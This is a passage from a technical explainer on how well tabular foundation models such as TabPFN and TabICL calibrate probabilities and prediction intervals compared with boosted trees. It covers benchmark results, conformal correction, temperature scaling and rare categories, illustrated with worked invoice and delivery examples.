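| TabPFN v2 | 0.889 | 0.496 |
| TabICL | 0.890 | 0.494 |

The TFMs have the highest AUC but the lowest coverage scores. The difference in coverage was much larger on 20 synthetic datasets with heavy noise and poorly separated classes, where TFMs scored 0.61 and boosted trees scored 0.84. De Melo Costa and colleagues conclude that TFMs tend to make overconfident errors and that boosted trees remain more reliable for noisy data.

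The score itself is a likely cause of the disagreement with TabReliBench. It ranks the models in this table in almost exactly the reverse order of their AUC, with k-nearest neighbours, the weakest predictor, first. The age of the TFMs doesn't explain the disagreement, because TabPFN v2 and the first TabICL also had a lower ECE than XGBoost in TabReliBench.

### How a perfectly calibrated model can score zero

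De Melo Costa and colleagues include a class in the set if its probability reaches a threshold, chosen so that the true class reaches it in about 90% of the held-back rows. This works as intended when the model is right less than 90% of the time. When the model is right more often, the method has to drop some correct predictions to bring coverage down to 90%, which it does by returning empty sets.

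Consider two perfectly calibrated models that each predict late payment for 1,000 invoices. The first gives 950 invoices a confidence of 0.96 and 50 a confidence of 0.8, so it is right in 912 + 40 = 952 cases. The true class has a probability of 0.96 in 912 cases, which is more than 90% of the total, so the threshold is 0.96. The 50 invoices with a confidence of 0.8 fall below the threshold and get an empty set.

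The second model gives 700 invoices a confidence of 0.88 and 300 a confidence of 0.6, so it is right in only 616 + 180 = 796 cases. Reaching 90% requires lowering the threshold to 0.4, which is the probability of the less likely class for the 300 invoices, so those invoices get both classes.

| | Accurate model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 79.6% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold | 0.96 | 0.4 |
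| Coverage of empty sets | 0% (50 invoices) | none occur |
| Coverage of one-class sets | 96% (950 invoices) | 88% (700 invoices) |
| Coverage of two-class sets | none occur | 100% (300 invoices) |
| Overall coverage | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Size-stratified coverage | 0 | 0.88 |

An empty set can't contain the true class, so its coverage is always zero. Because the score is the lowest coverage of any group, the accurate model gets the worst possible score, even though its probabilities are exactly right and its one-class sets are more reliable than the weaker model's.

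We can only infer that this happened in the study. The formula for the score doesn't exclude empty sets, but the paper doesn't mention them, and the published code could handle them differently. The results fit the explanation. All the models have average scores between 0.49 and 0.64, which would be strange for sets with 90% overall coverage unless some datasets had scores near zero. If the score were 0 on some datasets and about 0.85 on the rest, just five more zeros among the 112 datasets would produce the gap of 0.04 between TFMs and boosted trees. The minimum is also sensitive to very small groups. If only three rows have a given set size, coverage for that size can easily be one in three by chance.

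The synthetic results are stronger evidence of overconfidence. In a balanced two-class problem with bell-shaped scores, the TFMs' AUC of 0.924 corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, and a calibrated model with that accuracy would produce no empty sets. TFMs may therefore be overconfident on very noisy data. But the paper gives no accuracy figures for these datasets and shows ECE only as marker size in a chart, so it is hard to tell how large the problem is. The experiment is worth repeating with newer models and a standard calibration measure.

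A company can avoid empty prediction sets by always including the most likely class. This never lowers coverage, so the 90% guarantee still holds.

### Tables where similar rows have different labels

Of the dataset properties that Zhao and colleagues examined, class overlap correlated most strongly with poor calibration. Their main measure of overlap is the share of a labelled row's five most similar rows that have a different label. If an invoice was late and three of the five most similar invoices were on time, its share is 60%. They averaged this share over the rows in each dataset and compared it with the median accuracy and median ECE of all 16 models. The rank correlation was −0.78 with accuracy and 0.64 with ECE, where 1 would mean that datasets with more overlap always had a higher ECE.

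Overlap unsurprisingly lowers accuracy. Its link with ECE is more worrying, because a model that can't separate two classes could still be calibrated if it gave probabilities near 0.5. However, some of this link is probably due to noise in the ECE measurement. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 rows has an expected ECE of about 0.010 if it is right 99% of the time and 0.045 if it is right 70% of the time. Datasets with more overlap would therefore have a higher measured ECE even if all the models were perfectly calibrated.

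The same applies to the finding that ECE is lower on larger datasets. Larger contexts may well improve calibration, but in this benchmark datasets with larger contexts also have larger test sets, which make the ECE estimates less noisy.

A company can compute the overlap measure on its own past invoices before it tries any model. But Zhao and colleagues use only numerical columns to find similar rows, and SAP's tables consist mostly of text, categories and codes. In such a table, two invoices could have similar amounts and payment terms but belong to very different customers, and they would count as overlapping even though a TFM can tell them apart. Checking calibration directly on several hundred held-back invoices is more informative.

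### Temperature scaling

If that check finds a problem, the simplest remedy is temperature scaling. It divides the log-odds of every prediction by the same number T, the temperature:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

With a temperature of T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.55. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. The user chooses the T that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out labelled rows. With two classes, changing T doesn't affect the predicted classes or the AUC, because the order of the probabilities stays the same.

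A single temperature can't correct every kind of calibration error. The overconfident model in the earlier 1,000-invoice example had a confidence of 0.99 for every invoice but an accuracy of 0.9. The best temperature is therefore about 2.1, which turns 99% into 90% and 1% into 10%. Confidence now matches accuracy, so the ECE falls from 0.09 to zero. But the treasurer who adds up the probabilities for the 800 "safe" invoices now expects 80 late payments instead of 8, although 50 are actually late. The classwise ECE falls only from 0.09 to 0.06.

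More flexible methods can correct classes separately, but they have more numbers to estimate. One of them, structured matrix scaling, recombines the scores of all the classes. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, reports that structured matrix scaling lowered ECE by 0.0125 and log-loss by 0.022 on average over a collection of multiclass tasks. Another method, CIR, lowered ECE by about as much and improved the Brier score, but raised log-loss by 0.10. A recalibration method can raise log-loss while improving the other two measures by pushing just a few wrong predictions close to certainty.

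### Do TFMs need recalibration?

*Beyond IID* tested structured matrix scaling on saved predictions for its multiclass datasets. Nine of the 11 models ranked better on log-loss with it, and the tree models gained a lot. Only TabPFN-2.6 and the neural network RealMLP got worse.

The result for TabPFN-2.6 fits the Bayesian argument. If the probabilities are already close to right, there is little to correct, and errors in estimating the correction from a limited number of rows can outweigh the benefit. But the other two TFMs in the study, TabICLv2 and TabDPT, were among the nine that improved with the correction. TabICLv2 was also pretrained on simulated tables, so that kind of pretraining doesn't guarantee well-calibrated output. RealMLP, which has no such pretraining, did better without the correction, as TabPFN-2.6 did.

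Evidence from non-tabular data suggests that one adjustable number can remove much of the TFMs' lead. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used TabPFN-2.5 to classify images, texts and sound recordings. A pretrained network converted each item into a row of numbers, and TabPFN was given a table of these rows with labels. The study compared TabPFN with eight other classifiers, including XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, in 22,820 trials on 14 datasets. TabPFN had the best average rank on both log-loss and ECE. At one representative setting, its ECE was about a fifth to a half of the others' average.

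This is encouraging because rows of this kind do not resemble the causal models that generated TabPFN's training tables. However, the eight competitors used their libraries' default probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to all nine models, the competitors' ECE fell to about that of unscaled TabPFN, and scaled TabPFN was the best. TabPFN's better calibration also did not produce smaller, and therefore more informative, conformal prediction sets.

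If the same holds for business tables, a company that already runs boosted trees could get most of a TFM's calibration by holding back some labelled invoices and fitting a temperature. No one seems to have compared temperature-scaled boosted trees with TFMs on a large collection of ordinary tables. A TFM would still have the advantage of needing no held-back rows, and its better separation of late payers from the rest would improve its Brier score.

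The experiments with TabPFN also appear to conflict, since scaling helped version 2.5 in one study and hurt version 2.6 in the other. The difference in scaling method may explain this, because matrix scaling estimates many numbers from the held-back rows and can fit their noise more easily than temperature scaling, which estimates only one.

### Averaging several predictions

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of shuffled copies of the table over which each TFM averages its predictions, from 1 to 32. Median accuracy and the median Brier score improved for all 11 models, and most of the gain came from the first few copies. Classwise ECE improved for only five of the 11.

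Averaging the probabilities from several passes can make calibration worse because it lowers confidence while it raises accuracy. Suppose one pass gives an invoice a 0.7 probability of late payment and another gives it 0.4. The first predicts late payment with confidence 0.7 and the second predicts on-time payment with confidence 0.6, so their mean confidence is 0.65. The averaged prediction is late payment with a confidence of only 0.55. Confidence drops this way whenever the passes favour different classes, and averaging never raises it above the passes' mean. Averaging therefore helps if the individual passes are overconfident, but if they are already well calibrated, the averaged prediction is slightly underconfident.

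The effects are small, and for most uses the gain in accuracy matters more than the drop in confidence. A company can reasonably keep the default of around eight copies.

Combining different TFMs helps even less. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* tested six ways of combining six TFMs on 153 classification tasks. The best method raised accuracy by 0.18% over the best single model and took 253 times the computation. The models mostly make mistakes on the same rows, which leaves little for a combination to correct. On a scale where 1 means two models are always right and wrong together, the average pair scored 0.96.

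One of the six combinations feeds the six models' probabilities into a logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each one. It did well on accuracy and AUC but ranked worst of the six on log-loss. The paper calls this a calibration trap and explains that the regression gains accuracy by sharpening the boundaries between classes. For example, if all six models give a probability of 0.9 and the regression multiplies the log-odds by 1.5, the result is 0.96.

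Logistic regression minimises log-loss on the rows used to fit it, so it ought to avoid this. It probably overfits, because six nearly identical inputs make the weights hard to estimate. Comparing the combinations by accuracy or AUC alone would not reveal the damage. The paper recommends a simpler method, which adds models to an average one at a time as long as the result improves.

### Fine-tuning

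A company with many thousands of past invoices may want to fine-tune a TFM, that is, to continue training its weights on the company's own table. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) built TabTune, a software library for this purpose, and measured calibration before and after fine-tuning on three collections of datasets:

| Collection | TabICL: ECE | TabICL: accuracy | TabPFN v2: ECE | TabPFN v2: accuracy |
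|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENT (155 datasets) | 0.022 → 0.077 | 85% → 77% | 0.028 → 0.029 | 85% → 85% |
| OpenML-CC18 (63) | 0.037 → 0.116 | 87% → 68% | 0.038 → 0.038 | 87% → 87% |
| TabZilla (27) | 0.037 → 0.153 | 87% → 57% | 0.043 → 0.047 | 88% → 84% |

After fine-tuning, TabICL's ECE rose by a factor of three to four, while TabPFN v2's barely changed. Tanna and colleagues attribute TabPFN's stability to its Bayesian design. But TabICL is also pretrained on simulated tables, and its accuracy fell by 8 to 31 percentage points, so fine-tuning made the model much worse overall. A more likely explanation is that the fine-tuning recipe suited TabPFN but not TabICL. Fine-tuning can therefore ruin a model's probabilities, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

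A second recipe worked better in most cases. It repeatedly splits the company's table into context and query rows and trains the network to predict the query labels, as in pretraining. TabPFN v2's ECE fell slightly on all three collections. TabICL's rose only to 0.036 and 0.043 on the first two, but reached 0.20 on TabZilla.

Two results suggest that the TabTune figures need checking. In the calibration table, fine-tuning only small added matrices gives exactly the same figures as full fine-tuning, although the two methods differ in accuracy. TabTune also reports that Mitra, without fine-tuning, has an accuracy of only 39% and an ECE of 0.22 on TALENT. De Melo Costa and colleagues found an AUC of 0.877 for Mitra on 112 datasets from the same benchmark, so TabTune probably ran it incorrectly.

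## Are the prediction intervals for numbers calibrated?

When context and query rows come from the same source, the 90% intervals of recent TFMs contain the true value close to 90% of the time. In TabReliBench, BART was the only conventional model that also reached this level, and it did so with much wider intervals. Coverage can still be much lower for some groups of rows when the average is 90%, and conformal correction does not reliably fix this.

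Suppose a TFM predicts a median delivery time of 10 days for a part. If a factory orders the part 10 days before it is needed, it will arrive late about half the time. To limit late deliveries to 5%, the planner needs the predicted 0.95 quantile, which is the upper end of the 90% interval. This might be 12 days for one supplier and 25 for another with the same median, so the planner would have to order from the second supplier 13 days earlier. If 15% of deliveries actually exceed the predicted quantile, parts will arrive late three times as often as planned.

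### Seven TFMs on 81 datasets

The regression half of TabReliBench uses the same sampling as the classification half, so no model had more than 5,000 labelled rows. Seven TFMs provided predictive distributions. These are the results on the median dataset:

| Model | R² | CRPS (in standard deviations) | PIT–KS | Total coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.881 | 0.134 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
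| TabPFN-3 | 0.869 | 0.135 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Causilo | 0.885 | 0.143 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.864 | 0.144 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.871 | 0.145 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| TabDPT 1.3 | 0.888 | 0.148 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.866 | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 0.846 | 0.168 | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| BART | 0.846 | 0.195 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.190 | 0.237 |
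| XGBoost, fixed settings | 0.570 | 0.363 | 0.355 | 0.349 |

PIT–KS is the largest gap, at any quantile level, between that level and the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile. For example, if 30% of deliveries arrive by their predicted 0.25 quantile, the gap at that level is 0.05. Total coverage error adds the distance between actual coverage and the 90% target for all rows to the same distance for a poorly covered group.

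On average, all seven TFMs ranked ahead of every conventional model on CRPS and on each calibration measure. Their remaining calibration errors may be mostly sampling noise. On a dataset of 1,000 rows, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected PIT–KS of about 0.04 and an expected total coverage error of about 0.05, which are close to the TFMs' medians.

### How XGBoost produced its intervals

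XGBoost had the widest intervals and by far the worst coverage. A wide interval can still miss the true value, as when it runs from 0 to 20 days and the shipment takes 30. The result depends heavily on how the researchers obtained the intervals.

XGBoost normally predicts one number per row. Zhao and colleagues trained it to predict 199 quantiles, from 0.005 to 0.995, with separate trees for each. They used the pinball loss, which for the 0.95 quantile adds 0.95 for each day by which the prediction is too low and 0.05 for each day by which it is too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when the prediction is the value that 5% of deliveries exceed. Training ran for at most 256 rounds. They used a fifth of the labelled rows only to choose the stopping point and settings, and did not retrain on all the rows or apply a conformal correction.

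This procedure seems to have made XGBoost's predictions worse overall. Its median R² was 0.57 with fixed settings, compared with 0.85 for BART, which also adds up trees. In the classification half, where XGBoost was trained normally, it was only about two percentage points less accurate than the TFMs. The result is good evidence against this procedure but weak evidence against boosted trees. A company could train XGBoost normally and build intervals from its errors on held-back rows. TabReliBench did not test this approach.

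A second benchmark, *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), compared 51 models and variants on 101 regression datasets. The boosted trees included versions of XGBoost that output full distributions, and conformal distributions built around XGBoost and CatBoost. The TFMs still did substantially better than the boosted trees on probabilistic scores, so their lead does not depend on TabReliBench's XGBoost setup. However, each model had at most 2,400 training rows, which Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge may slightly favour TFMs. A company with far more data could see a smaller lead.

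### Groups with poor coverage

Prediction intervals can have 90% coverage on average and still cover one group badly, like the foreign invoices in the earlier example. Worst-slab coverage finds the worst-covered group in one half of the test data and measures its coverage in the other half, because a group can look bad just by chance. With 30 separate groups of 50 rows, all with a true coverage of 90%, the lowest observed coverage would typically be about 81%. The test forms groups by dividing a numerical column into five bins of about equal size. For a categorical column, it merges the smallest categories until every group holds at least a fifth of the rows.

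Every model in TabReliBench had lower coverage in the selected group than overall. The difference was small for TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Causilo, and larger for RealMLP. BART's coverage stayed near 90% in its worst group only because its intervals were too wide everywhere else.

This is encouraging, but the test can miss problems that matter to a company. A supplier with 2% of the orders is far too small to form its own group. In a column with hundreds of suppliers, the merging step combines suppliers that may share only a similar number of orders. The test also examines one column at a time, so it could miss poor coverage for heavy parts from overseas if average coverage is fine for heavy parts and for overseas parts.

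Worst-slab error also doesn't help much in choosing between TFMs for a particular table. The models' worst-slab errors differ from dataset to dataset, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that only 19% of the variance in those differences is repeatable, even after averaging five random splits. A company that knows which suppliers or regions matter should measure interval coverage for them directly.

### Good predictions with bad intervals

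R² depends on how close the predictions are to the true values, while coverage depends on how wide the intervals are relative to the model's errors. If a new model halves the typical error from 4 days to 2 but narrows the intervals from ±8 days to ±2, R² rises and coverage falls.

A possible real case comes from Landsgesell and Knoll (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*. They compared TabICLv2 with RealTabPFN-2.5, a version of TabPFN-2.5 with extra training on real tables. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, TabICLv2's R² was 32 percentage points higher, but its 95% intervals scored 14% worse. They measured this with the interval score:

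interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside

Here α is the share of cases that the interval may miss. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and each day outside the interval adds 20 points to the score, where lower is better. An interval of 8 to 14 days scores 6 if the delivery takes 11 days and 6 + 20 × 2 = 46 if it takes 16. Raising the upper end by one day always adds 1 point, but it also subtracts 20 if the delivery takes at least as long as the new upper end. It therefore lowers the average score if more than 5% of deliveries take that long. Landsgesell and Knoll conclude that TabICLv2 was overconfident on the Ames data. That is plausible, but the score alone does not prove it, because needlessly wide intervals also score badly.

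In TabReliBench, R² was higher on datasets whose columns were strongly related to the target, while coverage errors tended to be larger on datasets with few training rows and few training rows per column. The intervals for a table with 300 past deliveries and 100 columns may therefore be unreliable even if the predictions look accurate. Some of this link is again an artefact of measurement, because small datasets also have small test sets, which make measured coverage noisier. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the expected total coverage error is about 0.05 on a dataset of 1,000 rows and below 0.02 on one of 10,000.

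### Correcting intervals with held-back rows

If a model's intervals are too narrow, the company can widen them with conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) introduced in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. For a 90% interval and 19 held-back deliveries, it works as follows:

1. Leave the 19 deliveries out of the context and predict a 90% interval for each.
2. Give each delivery a score, the larger of (lower end − actual time) and (actual time − upper end). The score is positive if the delivery fell outside its interval and negative if it fell inside.
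3. Sort the scores and take the 18th smallest, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount.

Suppose 4 of the 19 deliveries fell outside their intervals. The table shows these four and one of the others.

| Predicted interval (days) | Actual time | Score | Corrected interval for a new delivery with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 14 | 11 | −3 | 5 to 17 |
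| 5 to 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 to 10 |
| 8 to 14 | 16 | 2 | 5 to 17 |
| 20 to 40 | 17 | 3 | 17 to 43 |
| 10 to 15 | 20 | 5 | 7 to 18 |

The 18th smallest score is 3 (the largest is 5), so every interval grows by 3 days at each end. This widens the shortest interval from 2 days to 8 but adds less than a third to the width of the longest. If the original intervals are too wide, the 18th smallest score is negative and the same procedure shrinks them.

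If the scores have no ties, average coverage is between 90% and 95% with 19 held-back rows, and between 90% and 91% with 99. These averages are over many possible sets of held-back rows. With one particular set of 99, a company's actual coverage will typically be between 87% and 93%.

All of the permitted 10% of misses could still be late deliveries, which would be a problem for the planner. Romano and colleagues also describe a version that corrects each end of the interval separately. To keep late deliveries to 5%, the planner would use only the scores for the upper end and take the 19th smallest, since 20 × 0.95 = 19. In the example that score is 5, so the upper end for a prediction of 8 to 14 days becomes 19 days instead of 17.

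### Nine conformal methods on TFMs

Zhao and colleagues applied nine conformal methods to the seven TFMs and BART. Four, including conformalized quantile regression, use one correction rule for all rows. The other five adapt the correction to each row, either by giving more weight to similar held-out rows or by learning where the intervals are too narrow.

Conformalized quantile regression helped BART most, lowering its coverage to about 90% and making its intervals much narrower. The TFMs changed little because their coverage was already near the target. The intervals from TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-2.5 had covered slightly too few cases, so the method widened them.

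The researchers repeated the test at four target levels from 80% to 95%, which gives 32 combinations of model and target level. Six of the nine methods significantly reduced the error in average coverage in 24 to 27 combinations. No method significantly reduced the coverage error for the worst-covered group in more than 10 combinations. The simplest method, which gives every row an interval of the same width, increased that group's error in 30 combinations.

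A uniform correction fails here and, more surprisingly, so do the adaptive ones. Adaptive corrections need enough held-back rows similar to the row being predicted, and often there are too few. One adaptive method, posterior conformal prediction, returned infinitely wide intervals for 14% of rows at the 80% target and 44% at the 95% target.

The experiment also favored the conformal methods because it took the held-back rows from the test data, so the TFMs kept their full context. A company would have to take those rows out of the context, which could make the predictions worse. Landsgesell and colleagues found that a conformal wrapper around TabICLv2 did not improve its interval score. A company using a recent TFM should therefore check coverage on held-back rows first, and correct the intervals only if coverage is clearly too high or too low.

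### Different scores favour different models

CRPS and log-loss are both proper scores, but they penalise a model's errors differently. TabPFN models trained with log-loss treat the bins of the target as unrelated classes. If a delivery takes 12 days, log-loss penalises probability placed on 13 days as much as probability placed on 40. CRPS penalises probability placed on 40 days more, and TabICLv2's training loss approximates CRPS.

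Landsgesell and Knoll use two simple forecasts to show that the ranking can depend on how errors are scored. One forecast is always off by 0.1, while the other is exactly right in 95% of cases and off by 2 in the rest. For single-value forecasts, the CRPS equals the average absolute error, which is 0.1 for both. The first forecast is better on average squared error (0.01 versus 0.2), and the second is better on the average square root of the absolute error (0.07 versus 0.32).

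They also fine-tuned RealTabPFN-2.5 on a logarithmic variant of CRPS that penalises surprising outcomes more. This improved the 95% interval score in 75 of 100 comparisons, but the median gain was only 1.8%, and few companies would fine-tune a model for that. Choosing the evaluation score according to which errors do the most harm is more useful. For example, a planner who mainly worries about late parts could use a weighted CRPS that emphasises the upper quantiles.

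Extreme quantiles remain hard to check, and Landsgesell and Knoll warn that no scoring rule can make up for missing data in the tails. For example, a spare-parts warehouse that wants to meet demand 99.9% of the time would need thousands of past orders to check whether its predicted quantile is right. TabReliBench measured coverage only up to the 95% level.

### Larger tables and clustered values

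*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) tested how well models estimate the full probability distribution of the target. It ran two versions of TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 on 39 datasets with 50 to 20,000 training rows. A tabular foundation model had the best density score on 82% of the datasets with 50 rows, 92% with 1,000 rows and 75% with 20,000.

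The TabPFN models ranked less consistently on calibration. On PIT–KS, they were near the top with 50 rows but seventh to ninth from 5,000 rows upwards. At those larger sizes, the best-calibrated model was usually a mixture density network, a neural network that trains on the table and outputs a blend of bell curves. Because these are ranks, the TFMs' calibration may not have got worse in absolute terms. The researchers also converted TabPFN's bins to 200 equally spaced points, which could distort its distributions when the target is very skewed. Even with these caveats, a TFM's intervals may not be the best available to a company with tens of thousands of rows.

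The TFMs also struggled when the target clustered on a few values. On BlackFriday, a dataset of shop purchases, a small neural network that learned the typical amounts beat TabPFN-2.5 even with 20,000 rows. Company data often has this pattern, for example when order quantities come in full pallets, or when customers who pay every Friday produce payment delays that cluster a week apart. An interval may still have the right coverage, but the model assigns probability to values that never occur.

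TabPFN-2.5 was tested on estimating the redshift of galaxies, a measure of their distance. With 50,000 galaxies as training data, it beat every conventional model on density scores, including those trained on all 500,000 galaxies. Its calibration was competitive with the best of them.

### Comparison with Gaussian processes

Engineers often use Gaussian processes when they need uncertainty estimates from few data points. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes, both with default settings, on six mathematical test functions and two standard datasets. The table shows some of the 95% interval scores, divided by the standard deviation of the target. Brackets show the part of each score due to true values falling outside the interval. Lower scores are better.

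| Problem | Training rows | Gaussian process | TabPFN-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling | 40 | 1.567 (1.523) | 0.656 (0.001) |
| Buckling | 160 | 0.056 (0.031) | 0.155 (0.002) |
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 400 | 0.033 (0.005) | 0.469 (0.024) |
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 400 | 1.588 (0.394) | 0.500 (0.033) |
| Elevators dataset | 720 | 1.685 (0.413) | 1.327 (0.297) |
| Pumadyn dataset | 1,280 | 0.950 (0.085) | 1.137 (0.231) |

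The three test functions in the table (Buckling, Griewank and Rosenbrock) have very little noise in these rows, and neither TabPFN nor the Gaussian process is consistently better on them. With 40 rows on the buckling problem, the Gaussian process gave very narrow intervals and missed badly, whereas TabPFN's were wide enough to avoid nearly all misses. With 160 rows, the Gaussian process had learned the function, and TabPFN's wide intervals became a disadvantage. On another almost noise-free function, TabPFN's intervals were still about four times as wide as the noise required after 400 rows. This matters for engineering simulations, but delivery times and sales are rarely so predictable.

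The Gaussian process did badly on Rosenbrock because its default assumptions about the function's shape were wrong. A different setting improved it considerably, but Johnson and colleagues found no setting that meaningfully improved TabPFN. On the largest problems, with 1,600 rows and 40 inputs, TabPFN took about 5 seconds on a GPU, while the Gaussian process took up to 15 minutes on a CPU.

TabPFN doesn't separate noise in the outcome from uncertainty about the underlying function, as a Gaussian process does. If it predicts that a delivery will take 5 to 30 days, a planner can't tell whether the range is wide because the supplier is erratic or because the supplier is new and there is little data on it.

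The same limitation affects totals. Suppose a retailer has 100 products, each with a 90% interval of ±10 units around its predicted sales. The 90% interval for total sales is about ±100 units if the errors are independent, but ±1,000 if bad weather moves them all together. A Gaussian process can estimate how the errors move together, but TabPFN predicts each query row without reference to the others, so its intervals don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

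## What happens with rare categories and rare outcomes?

When an outcome such as loan default is rare, the best TFMs rank cases slightly better than boosted trees, and in one experiment their lead grew as defaults became rarer. Neither kind of model can predict an outcome that is missing from its labelled rows. There is much less evidence about rare input categories, such as a supplier with five invoices, and errors on them barely change the usual calibration measures.

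Suppose a company wants to predict which of its suppliers' invoices it will pay late, and for what reason. It can run into four different problems:

| Problem | Example | What the context contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rare outcome | 50 of 10,000 past invoices were fraudulent | A few rows with this label |
| Rare input category | A supplier has sent five invoices | A few rows with this supplier |
| Category absent from the context | A new supplier sends its first invoice | No rows with this supplier |
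| Outcome absent from the context | The company introduces a new reason for delay | No rows with this label |

### How a good average hides a rare group

A model gives each of 10,000 invoices a 5% chance of late payment. For 9,900 of them this is correct, and 495 are late. The other 100 come from a small group of foreign suppliers whose paperwork is often incomplete, and 40 of those are late. In total, 535 invoices (5.35%) are late. The model predicted "on time" with confidence 0.95 every time and was right in 94.65% of cases, so

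ECE = |0.9465 − 0.95| = 0.0035

This would be an excellent result on any benchmark, yet the model underestimates the rate of late invoices from the foreign suppliers by 35 percentage points, predicting 5 out of 100 when 40 are late.

Proper scores hardly help detect this error, because correcting the prediction for these suppliers from 5% to 40% would lower the Brier score and the log-loss by less than 3% each. An automatic search like the one Zhao and colleagues use for intervals would also miss the group because it is far too small.

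A company that already suspects the group can find the error easily, because 40 late invoices instead of 5 is too many to be chance. Smaller suppliers are harder to check. If a supplier has ten invoices and the predicted 5% is correct, the chance of four or more being late is about 1 in 1,000. A company that checks 1,000 such suppliers should therefore expect to find one by luck, even if the model made no error.

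### Why common labels outweigh rare ones

TabPFN-3's decoder predicts with a weighted average of the context labels. Suppose a share r of the context rows is fraudulent, and for some new invoice the network gives every fraudulent row a similarity score s points higher than every other row. The softmax turns this into a weight eˢ times as large, so

p(fraud) = r eˢ / (r eˢ + 1 − r)

or, in log-odds,

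ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(r / (1 − r)) + s

With 50 fraudulent rows among 10,000, r is 0.005. If the scores are equal (s = 0), the predicted probability of fraud is 0.5%. To reach 50%, each fraudulent row needs 199 times the weight of a normal one, which takes a score advantage of ln(199), or about 5.3. If half the rows were fraudulent, equal scores would already give 50%.

This is Bayes' rule with r as the base rate and s as the strength of the evidence, so it is correct not to predict a rare label when the evidence is weak. But 50 examples may be too few to show what fraud looks like, which would make s too small. Boosted trees have a similar problem because they also start from the overall rate and need enough rare rows to find useful splits.

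Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, measured these weights in a simulation. Two majority groups each made up 45% of the context, and two minority groups each made up 5%. For the median query row from a majority group, 97% of the attention weight went to context rows from its own group, compared with 23% for the median query row from a minority group. That 23% is almost five times the minority group's share of the context, but most of the weight still went to rows from other groups.

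Other TFMs probably have the same problem. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (Shaheen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models generalise largely by finding relevant context rows and aggregating them well. When an outcome is rare, there are few relevant rows to find.

### Outcomes missing from the context

If a label appears in no context row, the decoder averages only zeros for it, so its probability is zero whatever the weights are. TabPFN-3 clips this zero to avoid an infinite value when it takes the logarithm, but clipping adds no information about the label.

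Suppose the company introduced "sanctions check" as a reason for delay last week and has no labelled examples yet. The probabilities of the old reasons will still add up to 100%, and the model may be 90% confident that a delivery note is missing even when the real reason is a sanctions check. Boosted trees fail in the same way, because they learn only the classes in their training rows. Recalibration doesn't help, because the held-back rows also lack the new label. One practical advantage of a TFM is that the company can add labelled examples to the context once it has a few, without retraining.

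The decoder formula works for any number of classes, but TabPFN-3 accepts at most 160. Earlier parts of the network add a learned vector for each class to the context rows, and Prior Labs fixed the number of these vectors before pretraining. *TabPFN-3* notes that a higher limit would have required few extra parameters. Prior Labs documents a limit of 10 classes for TabPFN v2, 2.5 and 2.6.

Even 160 classes can be too few for a company that wants to predict the ledger account for each invoice. Prior Labs offers an extension for this, based on error-correcting output codes. Each account gets a code, such as a string of digits. The model predicts each digit as a separate task with ten classes, and the extension decodes the predictions into an account. Three digits can distinguish 1,000 accounts, and extra digits let the extension correct some mistakes.

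The argument for calibrated probabilities applies to each digit but not necessarily to the accounts decoded from the digits. With 400 accounts, about 40 unrelated accounts share each value of a digit, and an account with three past invoices has little influence on the prediction for any digit.

### Suppliers with few rows or none

Most TFMs replace each category with a number. If 5,000 suppliers are numbered 0 to 4,999 in alphabetical order and each has about the same number of invoices, the numbers of neighbouring suppliers differ by only 0.0007 after standardisation. A network can hardly tell them apart from that number alone. The TabICL software prints a warning for columns with more than 40 categories and suggests using a better encoding.

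*TabPFN-3.5* describes a partial remedy. The model multiplies each standardised value by a set of learned frequencies and takes the sine and cosine. At a frequency of 1,000, for example, a difference of 0.0007 becomes about 0.7, which moves a sine from 0 to 0.64. The simulated training tables also changed, so it is unclear how much of the model's improvement on high-cardinality data comes from the encoding.

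Data scientists who use boosted trees often replace each supplier with its average outcome, which is called target encoding. scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, blends the supplier's average with the overall average and gives the supplier's average more weight when it has more rows. Suppose the overall rate of late payment is 5% and counts as much as 20 invoices. A supplier with 2 late invoices out of 5 then gets (2 + 20 × 0.05) / (5 + 20), or 12%. With 40 late invoices out of 100, it gets 34%.

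CatBoost does something similar internally, which may help explain why it ranked first on BeyondArena's high-cardinality datasets before TabPFN-3.5 appeared. A TFM has to infer from the context how much weight to give a few rows. It could do this better than a fixed formula, but nobody can look up the weight it uses.

Subsampling can leave a rare supplier out of a pass entirely. For large tables, Prior Labs recommends giving each pass a subsample of, for example, 100,000 rows. If the table has a million rows and the sampling is uniform, a supplier with five invoices will be missing from 59% of passes on average, or about five of the default eight.

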